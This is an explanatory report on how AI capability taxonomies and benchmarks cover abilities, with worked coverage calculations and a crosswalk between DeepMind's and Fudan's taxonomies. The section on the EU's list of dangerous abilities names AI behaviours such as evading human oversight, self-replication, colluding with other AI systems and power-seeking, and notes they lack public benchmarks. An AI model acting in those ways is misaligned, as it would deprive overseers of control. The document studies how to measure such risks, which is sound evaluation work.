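No method of combining scores can account for what nobody has tested. An ability can go unmeasured because the taxonomy has no category for it, its category has no test, or every test in its category examines the same small part of it.

Fudan's taxonomy divides memory into working, episodic, procedural and prospective memory, but has no component for semantic memory (knowledge of general facts), which DeepMind's framework includes. A question about the capital of Peru therefore has no obvious place under memory. Hudson found no public benchmark for 17 of the 41 work activities in the banking taxonomy, including staffing and negotiation. Other categories are tested only thinly, such as the 15 MedHELM subcategories that had one benchmark each.

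Missing categories are the hardest gaps to find because the taxonomy doesn't list them. An auditor has to compare the taxonomy with an outside source, such as a log of real requests. The auditor can find the other gaps by sorting existing tests into the taxonomy and counting the tests in each category.

### How to calculate coverage

The usual count is coverage, which Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define in this way:

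coverage = paths that at least one test item reaches ÷ all paths in the taxonomy

A path runs from the root of the tree to a leaf, one of the lowest categories. Each leaf has exactly one path, so counting paths is the same as counting leaves. An auditor can also count branches, which are higher up. For example, a tree with two branches of three leaves each can be counted as six leaves or two branches.

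| Branch | Leaf | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Deduction | 400 |
| Reasoning | Analogy | 90 |
| Reasoning | Induction | 0 |
| Memory | Working memory | 4 |
| Memory | Episodic memory | 0 |
| Memory | Prospective memory | 0 |

The items fall under three of the six leaves and both branches, so coverage is 50% by leaf and 100% by branch. Adding 10,000 more deduction items would not change either figure.

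If an auditor requires at least five items, working memory no longer counts, and coverage from the same tests drops to 33% by leaf and 50% by branch. Coverage also depends on how the builder divides the tree. Splitting prospective memory into four kinds would make nine leaves and lower coverage by leaf from 50% to 33%, even with the same tests. A coverage figure means little without the level, the minimum number of items and the list of tests used to calculate it.

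### What researchers study

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* describes how the Fudan team used its taxonomy to map recent research. The team screened 31,505 papers published at four leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025 and kept the 15,934 in which a language model was central.

Three models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) independently labelled each paper with the domains and components it studied. They marked the evidence for a domain as strong if the paper studied that ability directly, for example with a dedicated benchmark or experiment, and as weak if the ability came up only indirectly. A majority vote settled the papers on which the models mostly agreed. The remaining 8,583 papers (27% of those screened) went to a fourth model, Claude Opus 4.8, along with the earlier labels.

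The table counts only strong evidence. Its last two columns give the two most common components and the share of the domain's papers that studied each.

| Domain | Papers | Share of all papers | Most common component | Next most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic competence | 3,551 | 22.3% | Sentence meaning (91%) | Word meaning (87%) |
| Reasoning | 3,388 | 21.3% | Deduction (68%) | Induction (63%) |
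| Planning and decision-making | 2,149 | 13.5% | Comparing and choosing options (93%) | Generating options (78%) |
| Perception | 1,954 | 12.3% | Pattern recognition (99%) | Combining senses or cues (71%) |
| Memory | 916 | 5.7% | Working memory (69%) | Episodic memory (41%) |
| Attention | 722 | 4.5% | Selective attention (99%) | Sustained attention (22%) |
| Pragmatic competence | 560 | 3.5% | Suiting language to context (98%) | Inferring implied meaning (67%) |
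| Metacognition | 482 | 3.0% | Monitoring (98%) | Regulation (57%) |
| Social reasoning and interaction | 281 | 1.8% | Using context (82%) | Judging appropriateness (77%) |
| Emotion | 162 | 1.0% | Recognition (99%) | Understanding (65%) |
| Theory of mind | 114 | 0.7% | Perspective taking (82%) | Intentions (81%) |
| Moral reasoning | 100 | 0.6% | Judgement (100%) | Motivation (20%) |
| Cultural competence | 95 | 0.6% | Cultural knowledge (100%) | Adapting practice (63%) |
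| Creativity and innovation | 75 | 0.5% | Producing ideas (100%) | Flexible thinking (79%) |

All 14 domains have been studied, even creativity, which has 75 papers, but six domains each account for less than 2% of the research. Reasoning's large share is consistent with Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, in which reasoning made up 18.5% of everything tested.

Across domains, the most common component appeared in a median of 97.9% of papers, and the next most common in a median of 66%. The first figure makes research look narrower than it is, because one paper can study several components. Papers on semantic competence, for example, usually covered several aspects of meaning. Some of the most common components are also so close to the definition of their domain that nearly any paper would qualify, as with perception, which would be hard to study without studying pattern recognition.

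Attention and moral reasoning seem to have been studied narrowly. All 100 papers on moral reasoning examined judgement, but only 11 examined whether a model acts on its judgement. Acting well is at least as important when a model can send emails or move money.

The evidence that the labels are accurate is limited. Two cognitive scientists independently labelled 50 papers and agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. This suggests that people can apply the domains fairly consistently, but not that the models label papers as an expert would. The sample is also too small to check the rare domains. If half of the 50 papers were relevant, only about one would be expected to fall in any of the six least-studied domains.

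A topic with few papers may still be measured well, because one good benchmark may be enough for some purposes. The count also leaves out psychology journals, which might contain work on theory of mind. The count is better evidence of what AI researchers find interesting or convenient than of which tests exist.

The results also suggest that the taxonomy may be missing categories. The team found strong evidence for the Primitive layer in 3,239 papers, the Constructed layer in 5,294 and the Integrative layer in 2,937. These add up to at most 11,470 different papers, so at least 4,464 (28%) directly study none of the 14 domains. Many of these may be about training methods, but some could concern abilities that the taxonomy lacks. Reading a random sample of them would be an easy way to find out.

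Tests can also miss combinations of abilities. Fudan's team measured this with lift, the number of papers that study two domains together divided by the number expected if the domains were unrelated. Semantic competence and planning appear together in 446 papers, against an expected 479, for a lift of 0.93. That is surprisingly low, given that an agent working from written instructions needs both. Theory of mind and social reasoning have a lift of 31, with 62 papers against an expected two. But both domains include a component on taking another person's perspective, so one experiment can easily count towards both.

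### The EU's list of dangerous abilities

An empty category is more worrying when a regulator has already decided that it matters. The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", such as severe threats to public health or safety. The accompanying Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities for developers to assess. A capability is something a model can do, such as write a convincing lie, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as lie without being asked to.

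In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well public benchmarks cover this list. They took all 194,955 questions from six benchmarks: MMLU, BBQ, BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the team had three models label the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so the team used it to label every question.

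| Questions | Capabilities | Propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | None | Hallucination (104,640); discriminatory bias (56,249); unreliable performance (36,258) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Handling images, audio and other media (9,502) | Using capabilities harmfully (1,857); lawlessness (1,353) |
| 100 to 999 | Long-term planning (851); manipulation and deception (642); controlling physical systems (277); using tools (191); learning new tasks (169) | Misalignment with human intent (813) |
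| 1 to 99 | Cyberattacks (31); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (17); reasoning about itself (11); autonomy (5) | Power-seeking and resistance (15) |
| 0 | Evading human oversight; self-replication and self-improvement; automated AI research | Colluding with other AI systems; conflict with other AI systems |

Of the 22 categories, 17 have at least one question, which is 77% coverage. Coverage falls to 55% if a category needs at least 100 questions to count, and to 27% if it needs at least 1,000.

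Some categories are poorly measured despite having many questions, in one case 56,249. About 85% of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination, even though the model may not know the answer. Most of the questions on images and other media only describe something visual in words. The misalignment questions are mostly from philosophy exams, and a model can know a lot about ethical theories without acting on any of them. BBQ supplies 96% of the bias questions, and Ai2's later analysis found that BBQ scores correlate much more strongly with reasoning than with safety.

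The abilities with zero benchmark coverage have attracted the most concern, because evading oversight, self-replication and automated AI research are central to scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone can't provide the evidence that the Code of Practice requires. Their evidence supports this well for the six benchmarks they studied, but some evaluators do test for these abilities.

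One reason for these gaps is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public documents of five developers and found that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on biosecurity tests from SecureBio. They then left those tests out of their six benchmarks, which partly explains why only 17 questions concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. WMDP, the benchmark of dangerous knowledge that Ai2 analysed, is also missing. Automated AI research has public tests too. Wang and colleagues studied MLE-Bench, a 2024 test of machine learning engineering, and MLGym, a 2025 test for AI research agents, among others.

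Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations from groups such as METR and Apollo, but reply that confidential tests don't help with public accountability. This is a fair point, because even if a developer has good evidence about whether its model evades oversight, customers can't check tests they can't see. The zeros are best read as describing what the most widely cited public benchmarks contained in August 2025, not what developers and testing institutes measure in 2026.

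The labelling is also least certain for the rarest categories. All 15 questions on power-seeking come from Humanity's Last Exam, and the experts' sample included only 30 of that benchmark's 2,500 questions. The chance that even one of the 15 was among them is about 17%, so the sample probably didn't test Gemini's accuracy on this category. Still, the zeros for evading oversight and for collusion are believable, because a multiple-choice question gives a model no overseer to deceive and no other AI system to collude with. To fill these gaps, testers would have to put models in situations where they can act.

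Prandi and colleagues also group the categories into four broad risks, and report 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation and 0.4% for loss of control. These figures are shares of all the questions, not of categories, so adding a thousand unrelated maths problems would change them. They can also mislead in both directions. The manipulation figure includes every question on hallucination and bias, but only 642 questions are about manipulation itself. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 are the misalignment questions, leaving 31 others.

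### Benchmarks and real jobs

In March 2026, Wang and colleagues compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with O\*NET, the US database of occupations, which was not designed for evaluating AI. In an agent benchmark, a model must complete a task by taking several actions, such as searching a website and filling in a form.

The team built two trees from O\*NET. The domain tree has 23 job families, such as legal work, which divide into occupations and then into specific tasks. The skill tree has four broad categories, which divide into nine groups and then into 41 work activities, such as getting information. GPT-5 matched each benchmark task to every path that seemed relevant. To save money, the team used 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks, sampling each large benchmark until new tasks added little coverage. In a manual check of 90 tasks, agreement between two annotators and GPT-5 was 90.9% for domains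 and 89.3% for skills.

The tasks covered 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. Wang and colleagues explain that one task can involve several general skills but usually belongs to a narrow area of work. Preparing a budget, for example, involves getting information, analysing it and working with computers, but mostly concerns finance.

The 56.5% figure also seems to count job families, which would mean that benchmarks reach just over half of them, a much weaker claim than reaching half of all work. The formula refers to complete paths, but 13 of 23 job families is 56.5%, and every benchmark's domain score is a multiple of 1/23. If the scores counted specific tasks instead, the benchmark GDPval's 220 examples would have to cover nearly half of the 5,806 computer-based tasks in the tree, or about 13 each.

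Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, released in October 2026, uses a stricter count. The company had an AI model match prompts from 29 agent benchmarks to O\*NET tasks, and counted a task as covered only if at least five prompts matched it. It counted an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks was. Hudson's study of banking is another comparison, because it uses the same 41 work activities as the skill tree.

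| What counts as a category | Wang and colleagues (43 benchmarks) | Mercor (29 benchmarks, at least five prompts) | Hudson (452 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job families | 13 of 23 (57%) | 16 of 22 (73%) | – |
| Occupations | – | 208 of 923 (23%) | – |
| Specific tasks | – | 924 of 18,797 (5%) | – |
| Work activities | 35 of 41 (85%) | – | 24 of 41 (59%) |

Most of the apparent disagreement between Mercor's 208 occupations and the 56.5% found by Wang and colleagues comes from counting at different levels. Mercor's figure falls from 73% at the top of the tree to 5% at the bottom. At the level of job families, Mercor reports higher coverage than Wang and colleagues, despite its stricter rule and shorter list of benchmarks.

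Even "covered" occupations are mostly untested. The 924 covered tasks are spread over 208 occupations, an average of between four and five each, while the average occupation in O\*NET has about 20. Mercor lists 22 tasks for lawyers, from drafting contracts to supervising legal assistants, but five prompts about contracts would be enough for the whole occupation to count as covered.

The minimum of five prompts has a larger effect near the bottom of the tree, where each category has fewer prompts. It also protects against labelling errors. Suppose the AI model makes 1,000 wrong matches, scattered at random over the 18,797 tasks. If one prompt were enough to count a task as covered, these errors alone would add up to about 970 covered tasks, more than Mercor's actual total. With a minimum of five, they would almost certainly cover none.

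Five prompts are too few to measure how good a model is at a task. If a model answers all five correctly, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is above about 55%. The five-prompt threshold is reasonable for deciding whether anyone has seriously tried to test a task, but not whether the test is adequate.

Estimates of coverage depend heavily on how benchmarks are matched to work activities. Hudson used ten times as many benchmarks as Wang and colleagues but found fewer work activities covered. Hudson matched whole benchmarks to the activities they exercise, whereas Wang and colleagues matched individual tasks, and their list included social simulations and robotics. Hudson's conclusion that public benchmarks provide no evidence about negotiation, for example, might not hold if individual tasks were examined.

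Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. This includes physical work, such as roofing, that nobody would give to a language model. Mercor has an interest in the result because it makes benchmarks, includes them in the count and hopes to help fill the gaps it finds. It excluded benchmarks that leading models have already mastered and limited how many it counted per job family. Both choices lower coverage. The company calls its results provisional and says that any incomplete list of benchmarks will make coverage look too low.

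In both studies, benchmarks are concentrated in a few kinds of work. Wang and colleagues found that they focus heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that management is 88% digital and legal work 70%, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples concern management and 0.3% concern legal work. Mercor found that benchmarks cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders favour work that is easy to describe and check. Developers can check a program by running tests, but it can take years to find out whether a manager made a good decision.

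### Is full coverage a sensible aim?

A benchmark can easily cover every category in a taxonomy and still measure each one poorly. One item for each of Fudan's 91 components would cover the whole taxonomy, but nobody could learn much about a model from 91 questions. Estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 items for each component or task. Writing 9,100 items for Fudan's taxonomy is feasible, but writing nearly 1.9 million for O\*NET's tasks is not.

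Some categories also aren't worth covering, such as the conversion of physical inputs into neural activity in Fudan's taxonomy and manual work in O\*NET. The Fudan paper argues that tests don't need to cover every domain equally, as long as their coverage is explicit and suits the intended use.

For a broad question, such as how well a model does office work in general, a random sample is better than full coverage. A tester could pick 200 of O\*NET's tasks at random, giving tasks that take up more working hours a higher chance of selection, and write one good item for each. This would cover only about 1% of the tasks, but the estimate of the model's average success rate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. Mercor's 924 tasks are about five times as many, but they can't support such an estimate because benchmark builders didn't choose them at random.

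Testing a random sample of categories is not enough when a single failure could be a disaster. Excellent results on hallucination don't make up for a lack of evidence about whether a model helps people build weapons. The EU's list has only 22 categories, each included because it could contribute to serious harm, so it makes sense to insist on adequate tests for all of them.

An area can also go unmeasured because few models have been tested on its benchmarks. Hudson distinguishes the number of benchmarks for a banking area from the number of models with scores on them, and treats fewer than three scores as sparse evidence. Evidence is noticeably sparser in areas that depend on specialist tests of finance or compliance. A bank may find a suitable test but no published result for the model it wants to buy.

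Testing every category in a taxonomy, even with good tests, can't reveal a category that the taxonomy lacks. O\*NET describes work that people do, so it has no task for evading human oversight or making copies of oneself. A developer could test a model on all 18,797 tasks and still not learn whether it can do either.

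## How can two taxonomies be compared?

Two taxonomies can use the same label for different abilities, or different labels for the same ability. For example, Google DeepMind's and Fudan's taxonomies both include procedural memory. In DeepMind's, it means keeping track of the actions a skill requires, and acquiring the skill is a separate ability called procedural learning. Fudan's definition covers both acquiring and performing skills. A test of how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar card game would therefore count as procedural memory in Fudan's taxonomy but not in DeepMind's.

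### How to make a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. It should compare the categories' definitions rather than their labels, and a practical way to do this is to look for test items that fit one category but not the other.

| Items that fit only category A | Items that fit only category B | Items that fit both | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
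| None | None | Some | Equal |
| Some | None | Some | A is broader |
| None | Some | Some | A is narrower |
| Some | Some | Some | Overlapping |
| Some | – | None, for any category in the other tree | A is absent from the other tree |

The levels also have to be comparable. DeepMind's top level has ten faculties, but Fudan's has three layers, which are groups of abilities rather than abilities themselves. The faculties correspond better to Fudan's 14 capability domains, one level down, which gives 140 pairs to check. Comparing DeepMind's roughly 45 abilities with Fudan's 91 subskills would give about 4,100 pairs, so it makes sense to start higher up and go down only where the definitions overlap. Before marking a category "absent", though, the person making the crosswalk has to search the whole other tree, because a match may have a different parent.

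A crosswalk also shows which scores testers can carry over from one taxonomy to the other. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* adapts its taxonomy from a catalogue by the AI Verify Foundation. It merges language understanding and language generation into one category, because current models usually combine them. Testers can calculate a merged score from the old scores for understanding and generation, but they can't recover the original two from a merged score.

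### DeepMind's tree against Fudan's

This crosswalk uses the full definitions in the appendices to both papers. The third column describes DeepMind's category relative to Fudan's.

| DeepMind | Fudan | Relation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention | Broader | DeepMind adds capacity, or how much a system can focus on at once |
| Memory | Memory | Overlapping | Only DeepMind includes general facts and forgetting; only Fudan includes working memory |
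| Reasoning | Reasoning | Overlapping | Only DeepMind includes arithmetic; only Fudan includes causal reasoning |
| Metacognition (basic) | Metacognition (Integrative layer) | Mostly narrower | Fudan adds critical thinking and monitoring thought in groups |
| Planning, under executive functions | Planning and decision-making | Narrower | Fudan adds weighing evidence, choosing an option and carrying it out |
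| Working memory, under executive functions | Working memory, under memory | Roughly equal | The parent category |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind; social reasoning and interaction | Overlapping | Only DeepMind lists deception and persuasion |
| Learning | No domain | Mostly absent | Fudan has parts of it under perception and memory |
| Generation | No domain | Mostly absent | Fudan includes producing language, but has no subskill for using tools or controlling a computer |
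| No faculty | Creativity and innovation | Partly covered | DeepMind has cognitive flexibility and knowledge discovery |
| No faculty | Cultural competence | Partly covered | DeepMind has social and cultural knowledge, under memory |
| No faculty | Moral reasoning | Mostly absent | DeepMind's social skills include following social norms |

One of the largest differences is how the trees handle language. The Fudan taxonomy has two language domains, while DeepMind's has no language faculty. Burnell and colleagues instead put understanding language under perception, producing it under generation, acquiring new vocabulary under learning, and knowing linguistic facts under memory. A model that is bad at Estonian could therefore look weak in four DeepMind faculties.

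Neither tree has a top-level category for mathematics or code, so both subjects are easy to overlook. DeepMind's tree lists arithmetic, mathematical problem solving and algorithmic problem solving as abilities, and has separate entries for understanding and writing code. Neither subject appears in any of Fudan's 91 subskills, although both are standard in benchmarks. A tester using Fudan's tree would have to classify a maths problem by the reasoning and memory it requires.

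The two taxonomies also reverse the relation between planning and problem solving. In DeepMind's, problem solving is a composite faculty that relies on planning, among other abilities. In Fudan's, "problem solving and adaptive revision" is one of 14 subskills in the planning and decision-making domain, and means coping with obstacles while carrying out a plan. Matching the taxonomies by label would therefore pair a whole faculty with a single subskill.

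How much two taxonomies overlap can depend on which part of a paper the reader takes a definition from. In their discussion of creativity, Burnell and colleagues describe cognitive flexibility as including producing a wide variety of distinct ideas, which overlaps substantially with Fudan's creativity domain. In the appendix, they define it only as switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking, which overlaps much less.

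A good crosswalk also records why a category is absent. One of Fudan's three subskills of moral reasoning is moral motivation, or whether a model sticks to its stated principles under pressure. DeepMind's tree leaves this out as a matter of scope, because it is a propensity and Burnell and colleagues deliberately limited their taxonomy to capabilities, while calling for separate tests of propensities. Fudan's taxonomy has no category for tool use, which looks more like a gap, since the paper says the taxonomy is relevant to AI agents.

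### One result, two readings

Suppose a model scores 0.3 on a test that asks it to hold a list of words in mind and repeat them in alphabetical order, which both trees class as working memory, and 0.9 on every other component. If a tester averages the components in each category, the model scores 0.90 for memory and 0.80 for executive functions in DeepMind's tree, but 0.75 for memory in Fudan's. Someone comparing the two memory scores might think the results conflict, but they differ only because DeepMind's tree puts working memory under executive functions and Fudan's puts it under memory.

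The trees also lead to different explanations of the same failure. Suppose a model is often highly confident in wrong answers, which counts as poor metacognition in both trees. For Burnell and colleagues, metacognition is a basic building block, so this weakness could help explain failures in problem solving. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* places metacognition in the Integrative layer, where a low score may reflect a weakness in the ability itself or in the abilities that support it, and the Fudan team recommends follow-up tests to find out which. A developer using DeepMind's tree might start by training the model to judge its confidence better, while one using Fudan's might first test its memory and reasoning. Neither explanation has been established for language models, so it would be unwise to spend much on training before running both kinds of test.

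### Why LUX doesn't fit

LUX barely maps to either tree, because its categories are qualities of a deployed system rather than abilities. Usage fees, privacy and the user interface have no counterpart in DeepMind's tree or Fudan's. The closest match is probably in LUX's model confidence, part of which Levinson and Feldman describe as communicating uncertainty. That part overlaps with metacognition in both trees. LUX's statefulness, or use of earlier context, overlaps with memory.

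Accuracy, another LUX component, applies to every ability. A deduction test and a planning test both produce accuracy scores, so marking accuracy as "broader" than deduction would be misleading. A grid with abilities as rows and LUX's components as columns works better. Burnell and colleagues treat speed this way. They leave it out of their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and networks, but recommend measuring it across all of them.

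Abilities and system qualities can't always be separated cleanly. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, and concede that a system's measured intelligence then depends on the software around the model. If a model can search the internet, a test of historical facts may measure its searching instead of its memory. Connecting a search tool would then change results in both LUX's system integration component and DeepMind's memory faculty.

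### Which taxonomy is better made?

A crosswalk shows how two taxonomies differ, but not which is better. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 criteria, grouped under four headings, to judge taxonomies in software engineering (SE). The criteria apply just as well to evaluation taxonomies, and the last column gives examples of problems in DeepMind's and Fudan's.

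| Heading | Criteria | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Precise terms; one meaning per category; consistent terminology; accessible language | Fudan's "logical-semantic reasoning" is under language, not reasoning |
| Hierarchical coherence | Moves from general to specific; children belong to their parents; categories at one level have similar scope | Fudan's "innovative behavior cycle" includes generating ideas, which is also a separate subskill beside it |
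| Orthogonality | Meaningful distinctions; little overlap | Burnell and colleagues note that knowledge of one's own abilities could count as world knowledge, which is under memory |
| Completeness | Wide coverage; enough depth; even detail across branches | Fudan's planning domain has 14 subskills and its attention domain has three |

Nakashima and colleagues collected eight taxonomies that researchers had built by hand, including one that classifies the reasons software builds fail unpredictably. They used two automated methods to build alternatives from the same material. In TnT-LLM, a language model repeatedly writes and revises categories. CLIMB groups similar documents and then has language models name the groups. Language models acting as judges each read a taxonomy and a description of its purpose, and scored it from 1 to 5 on every criterion.

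On average, TnT-LLM's taxonomies scored within 0.02 points of the human ones, while CLIMB's scored 0.97 points lower. CLIMB did especially badly on overlap between categories, because documents about the same underlying problem don't always use similar words.

The reliability of these scores depends on the judge. Nakashima and colleagues first had two people and five models rate 11 taxonomies, and used Gwet's AC2, a relative of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, to measure agreement. The two people agreed with each other at 0.59. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with them at 0.52 to 0.71, but agreement was below 0.2 for Mistral Large 3 and below zero for Llama 4 Maverick. The team kept only the first three models as judges. On the other seven sets of taxonomies, these judges agreed with people about as well as the people agreed with each other, with average differences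 of 0.09 to 0.14.

This is good evidence that a carefully chosen model can stand in for a human rater, but the human raters were not very consistent, with agreement of only 0.40 on one set. The judges' scores also varied when they repeated their scoring five times on the cheapest dataset, by an average of 0.26 to 0.50 points depending on the judge. A gap of nearly one point is therefore meaningful, but a gap of 0.02 is not. Anyone using a different model as a judge would need to check it against human raters first.

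The completeness scores deserve the least trust. The judges saw the taxonomy and its purpose, but not the material it was meant to sort, so they could miss the same gaps as MedHELM's clinicians. The crosswalk is better evidence of completeness because it identifies specific omissions, such as mathematics in Fudan's tree and emotion regulation in DeepMind's.

Nakashima and colleagues also tested whether better-rated taxonomies are easier to use. They had the three judge models label the original documents independently and measured how often the labels matched. Agreement was higher for taxonomies with less overlap (a correlation of 0.31) and more balanced branches (0.29), but had no clear relation to coverage or depth. These correlations are modest, and because the same models rated the taxonomies and labelled the documents, the results may be weaker evidence of how people would use the taxonomies.

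Agreement also tended to fall at lower levels. In a four-level human taxonomy of problems in quantum software, it dropped from 0.53 at the top level to 0.43 at the bottom. The agreement of 0.70 between Fudan's two experts covered only the 14 domains, so there is reason for caution about its subskills.

Software can also compare trees directly, though less reliably than a person who has the definitions. One measure in the study, heading soft recall, is the share of one tree's categories that have a similarly worded match in the other. It doesn't penalise extra categories. TnT-LLM scored 0.96 on the quantum software problems even though it produced an average of 307 categories, against 92 in the human taxonomy. A second measure, based on the changes needed to turn one tree into the other, correctly showed that CLIMB's smaller trees were closer in structure.

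### Comparing how tests are made

Even if two categories are equal, the tests under them may not be comparable. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta, 2025) proposes 27 questions, under five headings, to document how any evaluation works. Its examples include HumanEval, a test of programming, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Heading | What it records | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
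|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Who made it, when and why | OpenAI, 2021, for research | UC Berkeley, 2023, for research |
| Scope | What it tests | Solving problems by writing code | Following instructions over several turns |
| Structure | The data and how they are organised | 164 new problems with unit tests | 80 questions in eight categories |
| Method | How scoring works | Software runs the code | GPT-4 compares two models' answers |
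| Alignment | Evidence of reliability and validity, and known limits | Several test cases per problem; prompt format shifts results by 10% | GPT-4 agrees with people 80% of the time; the judge prefers certain styles |

"Alignment" here means the fit between a test and its purpose, not a model's alignment with human values.

The factsheets make it easier to see whether a difference between scores could come from the evaluation method. Suppose a model does well on one test of planning and badly on another. If the first test uses a language model as a judge and the second runs the plan in a simulator, the judge may be too lenient. The factsheets also record each evaluation's purpose. A quick test for developers needs to give detailed feedback on errors, while a test for deciding whether to release a model has to cover rare but serious failures.

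However, a factsheet is useful only if its answers are accurate. The MT-Bench card lists 80 questions but describes the design as a continuously updated arena, which sounds more like Chatbot Arena, the related voting site. Bordes and colleagues worked through three examples but didn't report whether two people would fill in the same card the same way.

### Which tree predicts better?

The strongest comparison would be to test which taxonomy's scores better predict how models do on new tasks. Researchers could give many models the same items, sort the items by each taxonomy and calculate two sets of category scores. They would then use each set to predict the models' results on tasks outside those items. If DeepMind's categories consistently gave smaller prediction errors than Fudan's, that would be a good reason to prefer them for choosing a model, regardless of how a judge rated their clarity.

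The comparison would need random groupings with the same number of categories as a control, because Fudan's 14 domains could beat DeepMind's ten faculties just by providing more scores. It should also include a single overall score, because general ability explains so much of the variation between models. One taxonomy would have to win on at least 15 of 19 new tasks, or 61 of 100, for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

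No published study appears to have run this test on two named taxonomies. The closest, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared statistical methods of predicting scores and found no significant difference between the two best. Zhou and colleagues compared ADeLe's ratings only with predictors based on the text of the questions.

*SkillEval* (2026) gives an example of such predictions for a single question. It uses 9,523 items and 100 machine-made skill clusters to estimate which skills each model has mastered. One held-out item involved either keeping to a word count or adapting a dialogue in Urdu. Models that had mastered only the word-count skill got it right 97% of the time, those with only the Urdu skill 42%, and those with neither 12%. The categories were useful for this one item, but the result doesn't show whether DeepMind's or Fudan's categories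 would have done any worse.

Existing benchmark results would allow only a partial comparison of those two trees. The benchmarks have many items on reasoning and language, but far fewer on creativity, social cognition or learning, where the trees differ most. Researchers would first have to write tests for these categories, choosing tasks without favouring either tree.
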